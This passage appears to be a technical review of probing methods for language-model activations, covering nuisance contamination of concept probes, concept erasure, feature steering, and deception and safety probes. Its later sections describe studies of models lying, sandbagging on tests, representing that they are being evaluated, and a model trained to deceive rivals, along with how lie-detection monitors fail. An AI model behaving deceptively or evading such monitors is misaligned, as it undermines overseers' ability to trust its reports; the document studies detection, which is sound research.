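| Very good service, bad food | 3 | −1 |
| Very bad service, good food | −3 | 1 |

A probe based only on service classifies all four reviews correctly, and the nearest reviews are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights service and food equally also classifies all four correctly, but each review is √2 ≈ 1.41 units from its boundary. Training therefore selects the second probe, and changing the food moves its score by half the class gap.

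Service and food agree in exactly half of these reviews, but they agree in both of the borderline reviews, which determine the boundary. Balancing the labels over the whole training set, as Klein did, therefore does not always prevent contamination, although it worked well for most of Klein's probes.

### Overlapping directions

Balanced training also does not remove a second cause. In the restaurant reviews, the direction that separates good from bad service had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 with the direction that separates good from bad food among reviews with the same service class, plausibly because both partly reflect praise in general.

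For the simplest probe, the effect of such an overlap is easy to work out. Let u be the difference between the average activations for good and bad service, and v the corresponding difference for food. With balanced data, the difference-of-means probe has w = u. Changing the food adds v to the activation and so changes the score by u·v, while the gap between the service classes is u·u. Hence

CF_N = u·v / u·u = cosine × (length of v / length of u).

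If u and v have the same length and a cosine of 0.7, changing the food moves the score by 70% of the class gap, even though the training data contain no correlation. On the real reviews, Klein found that this kind of calculation predicted how sensitive the difference-of-means probes were to food, with an average error of 0.11.

Logistic regression can do better by choosing a direction closer to perpendicular to v, but it then loses the part of the service signal that lies along v. With a cosine of 0.7, the remaining part of u is √(1 − 0.7²) = 71% as long as u. In Klein's simulation, where the signal was weak, the logistic probes kept most of the overlap. The service signal is much stronger in the restaurant reviews, which may be why the balanced logistic probes in the table have values of only 0.13 and 0.00.

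These are averages, however. With balanced training on Qwen, the median probe had a CF_N of only 0.07 on the restaurant reviews, but individual scores moved up or down by an average of 0.25. Some of that movement may come from the size of the rewrites.

### Choosing a probe and removing the nuisance

Researchers who can't collect balanced data can at least use a different criterion to choose among probes. Klein's most useful criterion is the AUROC on conflicting cases only, which for restaurants means comparing good service and bad food against bad service and good food. These cases make up only 1% of pairs, so they barely affect ordinary accuracy. Some of the near-best service probes on Qwen scored as low as 0.44 on them, worse than guessing.

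Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar check in 2022, using accuracy on the minority groups where the usual correlation doesn't hold. A high value doesn't prove that a probe is clean, because a score of −N, which measures only how bad the food is, also ranks the conflicting cases perfectly.

On Qwen, choosing the service probe by its performance on conflicting cases instead of overall accuracy lowered CF_N from 0.69 to 0.54 and AUROC by 0.012. For occupation, CF_N fell from 0.22 to 0.13 and AUROC by 0.001. This selection method requires nuisance labels for some development texts but no edited texts.

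Klein got larger improvements by removing the nuisance from the activations before training the probes. For food, this means finding the average difference between good-food and bad-food reviews within each of the two service classes and deleting both directions. When these probes were among the candidates, the conflict criterion always selected one of them. CF_N then fell to 0.34 for service and 0.03 for occupation on Qwen, and the average AUROC loss was at most 0.007 in all four settings.

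The same procedure lowered the AUROC more, by about 0.035, in an additional test on toxic comments, where the nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. Part of that loss is unavoidable because these mentions had the same correlation with toxicity in the training and test data, so a probe that stops using them will do worse on the test data. But the most accurate toxicity probes were hardly acceptable, because they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

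Klein compares food groups *within* each service class, whereas the standard method, from *LEACE* (2023), changes the activations so that their overall average is the same for good-food and bad-food reviews. The difference matters when service and food are correlated. Suppose they agree in 90% of reviews, and write a service score as aT + bN, where T is service and N is food (1 for good, 0 for bad). The score's average is 0.9a + b for good-food reviews and 0.1a for bad-food reviews. These are equal only if b = −0.8a, so the score has to go down when the food gets better and the service stays the same.

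He and colleagues prove the general result and show its effect on chest X-rays. They wanted to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. In their data, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Removing the tube information across all images reduced a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Removing it within each diagnosis reduced the AUROC only to 0.87.

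Even then, a logistic probe could detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.62 on new images. He and colleagues point out that they had only about 100 images of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Klein's conflicting groups are similarly small, with about 100 reviews each (2,000 reviews at 90% agreement), which may be one reason the service probe on Qwen still moved by a third of the class gap. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, also found that LEACE did well overall but struggled to generalize to unseen data.

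Earlier removal methods, which repeatedly trained a probe for the nuisance and deleted its direction, had a worse problem. A food probe trained on correlated reviews also uses service, so deleting its direction damages the service signal. Kumar and colleagues applied this method to classifiers that didn't use the nuisance, which should have left them unchanged. But when the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the nuisance, the classifier guessed at random after removal for every correlation above zero that they tried. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, reduced the damage by estimating both concepts together and requiring their directions to be perpendicular. That requirement looks doubtful for service and food, where the cosines are 0.65 or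 more.

Another option is to correct the score without changing the activations. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting each text to remove the target concept and keep everything else, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's. If a review scores T + 0.5N and the version without any opinion of the service scores 0.5N, the difference is T. The accuracy of the correction depends on the rewriting, so the rewritten texts would need the same checks as Klein's edits.

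### When the nuisance is the prompt

Klein's method works only for nuisances that somebody has thought of, and the wording of the prompt is easy to overlook. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël paired each of six texts announcing an evaluation with each of six describing ordinary use, and wrapped the resulting 36 pairs around identical tasks. Each pair produced a probe for whether a model represents its situation as a test. Noël then asked whether this signal gets stronger or weaker in larger models, since earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions.

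Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's performance and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wrapper. It was positive for 21 of the pairs and negative for 15. The results of both earlier studies fall within that range.

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to divide up the variance in performance. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of it. Much more came from models responding differently to the same wrapper, so a design with one wrapper had a reliability of 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Unlimited test items would raise that only to 0.021, but unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.54. A reading test with a single passage has the same weakness. These values come from only four models. Two other model families showed a similar pattern, but the sizes of the effects differed.

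The test items had their own nuisance variable, which was format. The examples labelled as tests were artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as ordinary use were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. When format and target coincide this closely, there are almost no conflicting cases, so neither Klein's leak measure nor the conflict criterion would be of much use. Somebody would first have to write multiple-choice questions that aren't tests, and tests that read like ordinary requests.

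Using varied wrappers also helps more than using many tasks when building the probe itself. With Noël's wrappers, the direction computed from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction computed from all the tasks.

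## Sentences with four known concepts: independent scores, shared effects

It is hard to change only one aspect of a real review, which is why Klein had to discard more than half of the restaurant edits. In a study first posted in December 2025 and published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by generating sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They wanted to know whether scores that each track one concept can also be used to control each concept separately.

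The grammar fills sentence templates with suitable words. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and about science. By default, the four concepts are unrelated across the 382,459 training sentences. The researchers created a correlation by oversampling positive sentences among those about science, and varied its strength from 0 to 1. The test sentences did not have this correlation, so a science probe that had learned to use positive wording would do worse on them.

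They used two small open language models, Pythia-70M (about 70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). For each model, they trained one linear probe per concept value (11 in total, such as "past tense" or "science") and several kinds of sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation into a longer list of numbers called features, ideally mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The features come without labels, so researchers have to work out which concept, if any, each one tracks.

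### Scores that track one concept

The simplest measure in the study is the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept value, the researchers found the feature that correlated most strongly with the label in the training data, measured its correlation with the label on the test sentences, and averaged the results over the concepts. For probes, they used each probe's own score.

Probes did much better than autoencoders until the training correlation reached about 0.9. The probes' results held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. This fits Klein's finding of heavy contamination when labels agreed 90% of the time. For two balanced yes-or-no labels, 90% agreement is a correlation of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.5 is 75% agreement. One type of autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of activations, held steady even at a correlation of 1.

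However, a steady average can hide some contamination. Suppose a science probe has the score T + 0.5N, like the contaminated service score, where T now marks science sentences and N marks positive ones. If half of the sentences are about science and, independently, half are positive, the score's correlation with T is still 1/√1.25 = 0.89. If the score is T + 0.2N, the correlation is 0.98.

Mueller and colleagues also checked that each probe was almost perfectly accurate on its own label and no better than chance on the labels of other concepts. T + 0.5N would pass this check too, because with a cut-off of 0.75 it always matches the science label and matches the sentiment label half the time.

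For the autoencoders, they used four more measures, from the framework in *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022). These are based on classifiers that predict each concept from all the features, and on how much each feature contributes to each prediction.

| Measure | High when | Result for autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | Each feature helps to predict only one concept | High |
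| Completeness | Each concept depends on only one feature | Low |
| Informativeness | The features together predict the concepts accurately | High |
| Explicitness | A simple classifier is enough to do this | High |

Disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of a feature's contributions. With four concepts, it is 1 for a feature that matters to only one of them, 0.5 for one that matters equally to two, and 0 for one that matters equally to all four. Completeness is the same calculation for one concept across all the features. By these measures, most features tracked a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Classifiers generally improved little beyond about ten features.

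These measures can mislead, as Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) showed in *Who Guards the Guardians?* by testing them on artificial features with known contents. When the concepts were highly correlated, the mean correlation coefficient reached 0.97 for features that mixed them. Mueller's test sentences avoid this problem because their concepts are unrelated. But Joshi and colleagues also found that when features outnumber concepts, as they do in sparse autoencoders, the disentanglement score can be too high for mixed features and too low for clean ones.

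None of these measures tests local independence, because each compares scores with labels, not with other scores. A science score and a positivity score could each track its own concept and still rise together among positive science sentences, perhaps because both respond to "brilliant". This would be easy to check. Each of the 48 label combinations has about 8,000 training sentences, so chance alone would shift a residual correlation by only about 0.01. The grammar could also generate new sentences that the probes weren't trained on.

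### Steering one feature at a time

To test whether the concepts could be controlled separately, Mueller and colleagues steered the feature that correlated most with each concept value. They set the feature to five times its highest value in the training data, rebuilt the activation, and ran the rest of the network. They used a second set of linear probes, at the final layer, to measure how much the log odds of every concept value changed.

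They summarized the changes with two ratios, both of which ignore the signs of the effects:

independence = effect on a concept of its own feature / total effect on it of other concepts' features

selectivity = effect of a feature on its own concept / total effect of that feature on other concepts

If several features change the past-tense score, past tense has low independence. If the past-tense feature also changes the sentiment and domain scores, that feature has low selectivity. Both ratios can exceed 1 because the denominator doesn't include the numerator, so they aren't percentages.

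The table gives the averages for three types of autoencoder. "ReLU" is the basic type, "Top-K" keeps only the 128 largest features for each input, and "shift" learns from differences between activations.

| Type | Training correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
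| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The denominator of each ratio sums the effects on seven to nine values of the other concepts, so a feature that moved every value equally would have a selectivity of 0.11 to 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to 3.4 times the intended effect, so the average side effect is about 40–50% as large as the intended one. At 0.84, the best average in the table, it is about 13–17% as large. Some individual features had selectivities of up to 1.29.

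The ReLU autoencoders had the lowest scores in most columns. They were also the least sparse, with about half of their features at zero for a typical input, compared with at least 97% for Top-K.

Correlated training data don't seem to be the main cause of the side effects. When the training correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, six of the twelve averages went up and six went down. Choosing features by their estimated influence on the final probes rather than by their correlation with the labels made the effects larger but slightly less selective.

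Some side effects may reflect associations that the network learned from ordinary text. For example, scientific writing often uses the passive voice, so steering the network towards science might reasonably make the passive more likely, even though the two are unrelated in the grammar. *Stories in Space* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Steering a model towards one concept also shifted its beliefs about others, and the size of the shift correlated with the distance between the two concepts in a map of the model's outputs (0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story themes).

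Mueller and colleagues report steering results only for autoencoder features, so their results don't show how selectively their probe directions would steer the model.

### Effects that add up

One possible explanation for the side effects is that features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the level of another. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features separately, adding up their effects on a concept, and comparing the total with the effect of steering both at once:

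effect of steering both = effect of steering the first + effect of steering the second.

They repeated this at five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times a feature's highest training value. The predicted and actual effects matched almost exactly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder, model and training correlation they reported. They call such features disjoint. A feature can therefore affect several concepts without interacting with the other features.

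The effects have to add up, whatever the network has learned, because the researchers trained the shift autoencoders on the final layer, where the probes also measure the effects. Steering two features there adds two vectors to the activation, and a linear probe's score for a sum of vectors is the sum of its scores for each vector.

Additivity isn't guaranteed for the other autoencoders, which work at a middle layer. But each layer of these networks adds its output to the activation it receives, so a vector added in the middle is still part of the activation at the end. If d is that vector and w is a final probe's weight vector, the score changes by w·d even if no later layer responds to the steering. This direct effect is always additive and could also account for some of the side effects. Subtracting it from the measured changes would show how much the later layers contribute.

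### Three properties that can come apart

The study involves three properties that are easy to confuse: independent scores, additive effects and selective control. A network with two numbers in its activation shows how they differ. Suppose h₁ equals one concept plus noise, h₂ equals another concept plus noise, and each concept has its own probe. A later layer uses h₁ and h₂ to compute two outputs, y₁ and y₂. We start with h₁ and h₂ at zero, then steer by raising one or both by 1.

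| Outputs | Noise in h₁ and h₂ | Scores locally independent | Effects add up | Steering selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ = h₁ + 0.5h₂, y₂ = h₂ + 0.5h₁ | Unrelated | Yes | Yes | No |
| y₁ = h₁ + h₁h₂, y₂ = h₂ | Unrelated | Yes | No | Yes |
| y₁ = h₁, y₂ = h₂ | Correlated | No | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, raising h₁ changes both outputs, although the two probe scores are unrelated once we fix the concepts. This is the pattern Mueller and colleagues describe, if we assume their scores would pass a test of local independence. In the middle row, raising either number alone changes only its own output, but raising both changes y₁ by 2 instead of 1. In the bottom row, steering works perfectly even though the scores are correlated.

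Local independence concerns only the scores at the layer where the probes read them. Low selectivity is therefore not evidence that two probes contaminate each other, and locally independent scores don't guarantee selective steering. Selectivity is necessary for changing a network's behaviour, but people who only want to measure concepts just need to know whether the probes share errors.

### Steering outside the normal range

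The side effects could come from steering too hard rather than from the features themselves. Steering to five times a feature's highest training value puts it outside its normal range, and a network may respond strangely to activations it would never produce itself. Input edits, such as Klein's, avoid this problem because the network computes the activation from readable text.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) builds this idea into a model of steering, which assumes that stronger interventions move activations further from their usual region and make the output less reliable. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked a language model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and found that the activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop.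 When they steered in a straight line from one day to another, cutting across the loop, the model's answer jumped between non-consecutive days. Steering along the loop instead moved the answer through the days in order.

Another reply is that the final probes may exaggerate the side effects. The researchers checked that those probes were accurate on ordinary sentences, but this doesn't show that they work on steered activations.

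Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) address both concerns in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three language models towards behaviours such as thoroughness and conciseness, using only steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent. A separate language model rated the text for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale, so the results don't depend on a probe.

Side effects were still common. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering in random directions changed ratings by about 0.007 points. Excessive steering strength and faulty probes therefore can't explain side effects in general, though they may explain some of those in Mueller's study.

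Correlations between scores also predicted steering effects poorly. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in steering effects across 67 ratings. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern in the same ratings accounted for only 9–10%. These results concern ordinary rather than residual correlations, but they support treating scores and steering effects separately.

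A correlation between two scores is also the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both steering effects when they have opposite signs. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

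### Mathematical concepts

Mathematical concepts allow a stricter test of concept readouts because their definitions determine how they are related. For example, every group is a monoid, but not every monoid is a group, so "monoid" is a parent of "group". Gangloff (2026) used such relations in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. A concept's vector is the average activation on texts about it minus the average over all concepts, and a text's readout is how far its activation lies along that vector.

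Readouts of related concepts were strongly linked even without steering. On average, texts about a structure scored 72–85% as high on its parent as the parent's own texts did. These scores reflected how close two concepts are, not which one includes the other. Texts scored no higher on a more general concept that includes their own than on an unrelated one at the same distance.

Shared vocabulary could explain these links. Word statistics from the texts showed the same pattern, and once Gangloff removed what those statistics predicted, the links no longer weakened with distance. This analysis compared pairs of concepts, so it doesn't test local independence among texts, but it suggests that vocabulary is worth holding fixed in such a test.

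Gangloff then steered two models with a parent's vector while they continued texts about one of that parent's children. At an intensity of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation. The parent's readout followed the steering only within a narrow range, up to an intensity of about 0.55. At higher intensities, the text became incoherent.

Subtracting the parent at an intensity of −1.3 raised the readouts of all 136 concepts, including the parent's own, which should have fallen. The readouts of the parent's closest relatives rose by 25 to 143 standard deviations, and the parent ranked only 62nd to 68th. Gangloff took these readouts by feeding the finished text back into the model without steering, so the subtracted vector wasn't in the activations. The rise more likely came from the text itself, which was incoherent and contained stray punctuation. If an analyst mixed such texts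 with ordinary ones, incoherence would be an omitted latent variable that made all 136 readouts correlate.

Readouts could also mislead at moderate intensities. On prompts unrelated to the concept, steering at an intensity of 0.55 raised the parent's readout by 0.21 standard deviations, but another language model used as a judge almost never rated the text as more about that concept. Inserting one real sentence about the concept, without naming it, raised the readout by only 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge often detected the change.

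Even with real sentences inserted, the parent's readout ranked only 44th to 86th of the 136, so part of the poor specificity comes from the readouts rather than from steering. The same could be true of Mueller's final probes. To test this, the grammar could generate pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as "The expert announces the parameters" and "The parameters are announced by the expert". If the outputs of the final probes for tense, sentiment and domain also changed when only the voice changed, the probes would be causing some of the apparent side effects of steering.

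## Deception probes: many detectors or one?

Mueller and colleagues knew which concepts their sentences contained because they wrote the grammar. Researchers studying deception don't know how many concepts there are to measure. White lies, evasive answers and forged evidence might all involve one internal state that a single probe could detect, or each might need its own probe.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for separate probes. They trained one for each of 16 types of deception and found that different probes worked best on different kinds of lie. But many of the probes' scores were strongly correlated, and the reason is unclear.

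### Probes from pairs of instructions

Their method builds on a probe that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. Training starts with a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The researchers insert this fact as a language model's reply under two system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), one asking for honesty and the other for deception. A logistic regression then learns to tell from the model's activations which prompt came before the reply. The researchers leave out the reply's last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the fact is true.

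Natarajan and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write 23 pairs of prompts. Sixteen pairs target types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, and seven are controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, role-play and hallucination. These are four of the 16:

| Type | The honest prompt asks the model to | The deceptive prompt asks the model to |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Answer directly and concisely | Deflect or change the subject without outright lying |
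| Counterfeit | Cite only real sources or evidence | Make up sources or evidence |
| Forgery | Admit when it can't support a claim | Fabricate details or evidence to seem credible |
| Partial truth | Give the whole truth | Leave out important details |

They read the activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model, and tested the probes on ten sets of the model's own replies. Five sets come from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie. The others include replies in which the model deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging) or lies to prevent harm.

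To find out what affects a probe's accuracy, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token choices. The prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the other three factors each explained at most 2.7%. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt explained 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, because a new prompt changes the intent while a new set of facts changes only the content. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. The 12 sets of facts were all short statements, whereas the prompts ranged from white lies to fabricated evidence. The prompts in a pair can also differ in more than intent. In the evasion pair, only the honest prompt asks for a concise answer, so the probe might partly detect conciseness.

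*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that the probes all scored the same fixed set of replies. The 70.6% therefore describes how much a probe's weights depend on its training prompt, not how differently the network represents different types of deception.

### What the clusters show

Natarajan and colleagues then correlated the probes' scores with one another and found five clusters, which they interpret as a smaller number of underlying directions for deceptive intent. Correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 within one cluster, from 0.52 to 0.90 within a second, and from 0.58 to 0.74 within a third.

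These correlations pool honest and deceptive replies, so some correlation is inevitable if the probes work. As a rough estimate, suppose half the replies are deceptive and two probes each detect them with an AUROC of 0.80. If each probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, its average score is 1.19 within-group standard deviations higher for deceptive replies. If the two probes' scores are also uncorrelated within each group, pooling the groups raises the variance of each from 1 to 1 + 1.19²/4 = 1.35 and their covariance from 0 to 0.35. Their correlation is then 0.35/1.35 = 0.26.

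For the gap alone to produce a correlation of 0.84, both probes would need an AUROC of about 0.999. The real probes were much less accurate, with an average AUROC of only 0.797 even when the best probe is chosen for each evaluation set. If both probes have an AUROC of 0.80, total correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 imply correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 among replies with the same label.

So whatever the probes in that cluster share probably varies a lot even among honest replies or among deceptive ones. It could be a single graded state, such as how strongly the network represents an intention to mislead. It could equally be an effect of similar training prompts, or a nuisance such as fictional writing, which the general probe often flagged. The prompts for counterfeit and forgery both ask for invented evidence, so their probes might correlate because they are near-duplicates. That would be surface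 dependence, whereas a nuisance that affects both probes would be underlying dependence.

Pooling the ten evaluation sets causes a further problem. One set, in which the model can lie to prevent harm, has 878 honest replies and 22 deceptive ones. It contributes more than half of all the honest replies but less than 2% of the deceptive ones. If two probes both responded to the topic of that set, their scores would correlate even if neither responded to deception.

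### Separating the explanations

A conditional analysis could distinguish these explanations, but nobody seems to have run one. The analyst would subtract from each probe's scores that probe's average for replies with the same label in the same evaluation set, then correlate the remaining scores between probes. Those correlations couldn't come from the honest–deceptive gap or from differences between the sets.

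Next, the analyst would need several differently worded prompt pairs for each type of deception. Natarajan and colleagues have only one pair per type, so the effect of the type can't be separated from the effect of the wording. If every pair had, for example, a terse, a formal and a conversational version, the analyst could compare probes within and across families of prompts.

Finally, the analyst would fit a single common factor and calculate Q3 for each pair of probes. If local independence holds, the expected Q3 for 16 probes is about −1/15 = −0.07, and simulations can provide a threshold for the largest of the 120 values. The explanations predict different results:

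| Source of the correlations | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One deceptive state | Correlations are weak among honest replies, one factor explains the rest, and the control probes don't share it |
| Similar training prompts | Correlations are similar among honest and deceptive replies, and higher within a family of prompts |
| A nuisance in the replies | Correlations fall among replies with the same level of the nuisance, and control probes may share them |
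| Several deceptive states | After one factor, probes for the same type still correlate across families of prompts |

The control probes are useful because a factor that raises the joking and role-play scores as much as the forgery score is unlikely to be deception.

This analysis needs every probe's score for every reply, not just the table of correlations. It also needs more deceptive replies in some sets, because with only 22 replies, chance shifts a correlation by about 0.2. Most importantly, honest and deceptive replies should come from the same scenarios, with role-play, fiction and length varied independently of honesty. EleutherAI has released a collection of difficult deception datasets from a lie-detection contest, which might supply some of the replies.

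### Sarcasm, recitals and role-play

There is already good evidence that deception probes share nuisance variables. Apollo Research noted that its probe scored ordinary chat much lower than the deception scenarios, and that it might partly detect text *about* deception.

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this with false replies that aren't meant to mislead anyone. In one test, the model plays an actor who has to recite the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, it is openly sarcastic or plays a game of giving only wrong answers. They tried two of Apollo's probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one trained with honest and dishonest instructions and the other with role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

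Both probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of the replies in these three tests and in a fourth with counterfactual statements. They wrongly flagged fewer than 36% of replies when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, or spoke as a visiting alien. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other probes or models.

Shared false alarms like these can make two probes strongly correlated even among honest replies. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 honest replies are ordinary and 100 are sarcastic. Each probe flags 1% of the ordinary replies and 90% of the sarcastic ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Both probes then flag about 81 of the same replies, compared with about 10 if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between the probes is 0.80, so holding honesty fixed does not remove the effect of sarcasm.

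von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied role-play on a larger scale. They collected 8,916 replies from three models to questions such as whether the Earth is round. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, the character's prompt always came with a false answer and the assistant's prompt with a true one, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

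They also built three tests in which the true answer has a property that usually goes with lying. In the *likelihood* test, earlier examples make the false answer more probable. In the *belief* test, the model plays a character who privately believes the false answer. In the *compliance* test, the model is told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

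The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It includes five of the earlier probes and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

| Training method | Separate prompts | Character's prompt only | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
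| Asking "Did you lie?" afterwards | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five earlier probes did well with separate prompts, but two fell below chance when both answers followed the character's prompt. On the compliance test, all five were below chance for truth. Compliance is exactly the reverse of truth in that test, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.03 for truth has an AUROC of 0.97 for compliance. The probes apparently score breaking an instruction as lying.

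This may explain an error that Natarajan and colleagues describe. In a scenario about Boeing, the model's role called for it to lie out of loyalty to the company. The model told the truth, but their general probe flagged its reply as deceptive.

The two studies of role-play, however, define deception differently. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false statements as honest because the character believes them. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false statements as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Apollo's instruction-based probe flagged only 4% of the peasant's replies, which is a success by the first definition but could be a failure by the second. Researchers have to choose one of these definitions before they can hold deception fixed in a conditional analysis.

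### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Sometimes the available data can't separate two explanations. Jayabahu shows this with a game in which a language model's system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
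| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the truth only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are then identical in every example, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

No test of local independence can separate the truth from the prescribed answer here, because fixing one also fixes the other. Two probes trained in the same way, one for each, have the same weights and a residual correlation of 1. A larger sample wouldn't change this. Data from rivals alone wouldn't help either, because the prescribed answer is then always the reverse of the truth, so the researcher needs both kinds of conversation.

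Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. Over three training runs, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth, which suggests that the model still represented it.

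The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels. The system prompt also states the bit, so the probe might just read a stored copy of it. When an instructed version of Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is some evidence against simple copying. Researchers may also have no labelled lies from a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

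Probes can also disagree after passing the same check. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfectly accurate with allies, but with rivals their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

Pairs of instructions have a related problem. The inserted reply is the same after both prompts, so the training label indicates only whether somebody asked for deception, not whether the reply is false. The data also can't distinguish an intention to deceive from an instruction to deceive.

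If the model writes its own replies, researchers can measure how often the two labels agree. When half the prompts ask for honesty and half for a lie, the agreement is

½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest prompt) + lying rate under the deceptive prompt].

In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest prompt and 68.8% under the deceptive one. The label for the prompt (honest or deceptive) therefore matched the label for the model's behavior (truthful or lying) in 78.5% of cases. The other 21.5% can help separate the two. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both prompts every time, so its labels never differed.

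### Harmful requests and unsafe replies

Safety probes can also fail to distinguish a harmful request from an unsafe reply. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model refusing a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. They trained one probe to detect harmful requests and another to detect unsafe replies, and the two scored this example 0.998 and 0.069 respectively.

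In Li and colleagues' main comparison, probes detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.98 but predicted unsafe behaviour with an AUROC of only 0.83. Compared with the best single AI judge for each task, the probes scored 0.018 higher on requests and 0.010 lower on behaviour. The researchers chose those judges after seeing the results, so gaps this small aren't reliable.

In the first study, item numbers in the prompts also correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues fixed these problems in a second study and trained new probes to predict from the prompt alone whether the reply would be unsafe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests. A probe that only detected whether a request was harmful would have scored about 0.5 among harmful requests.

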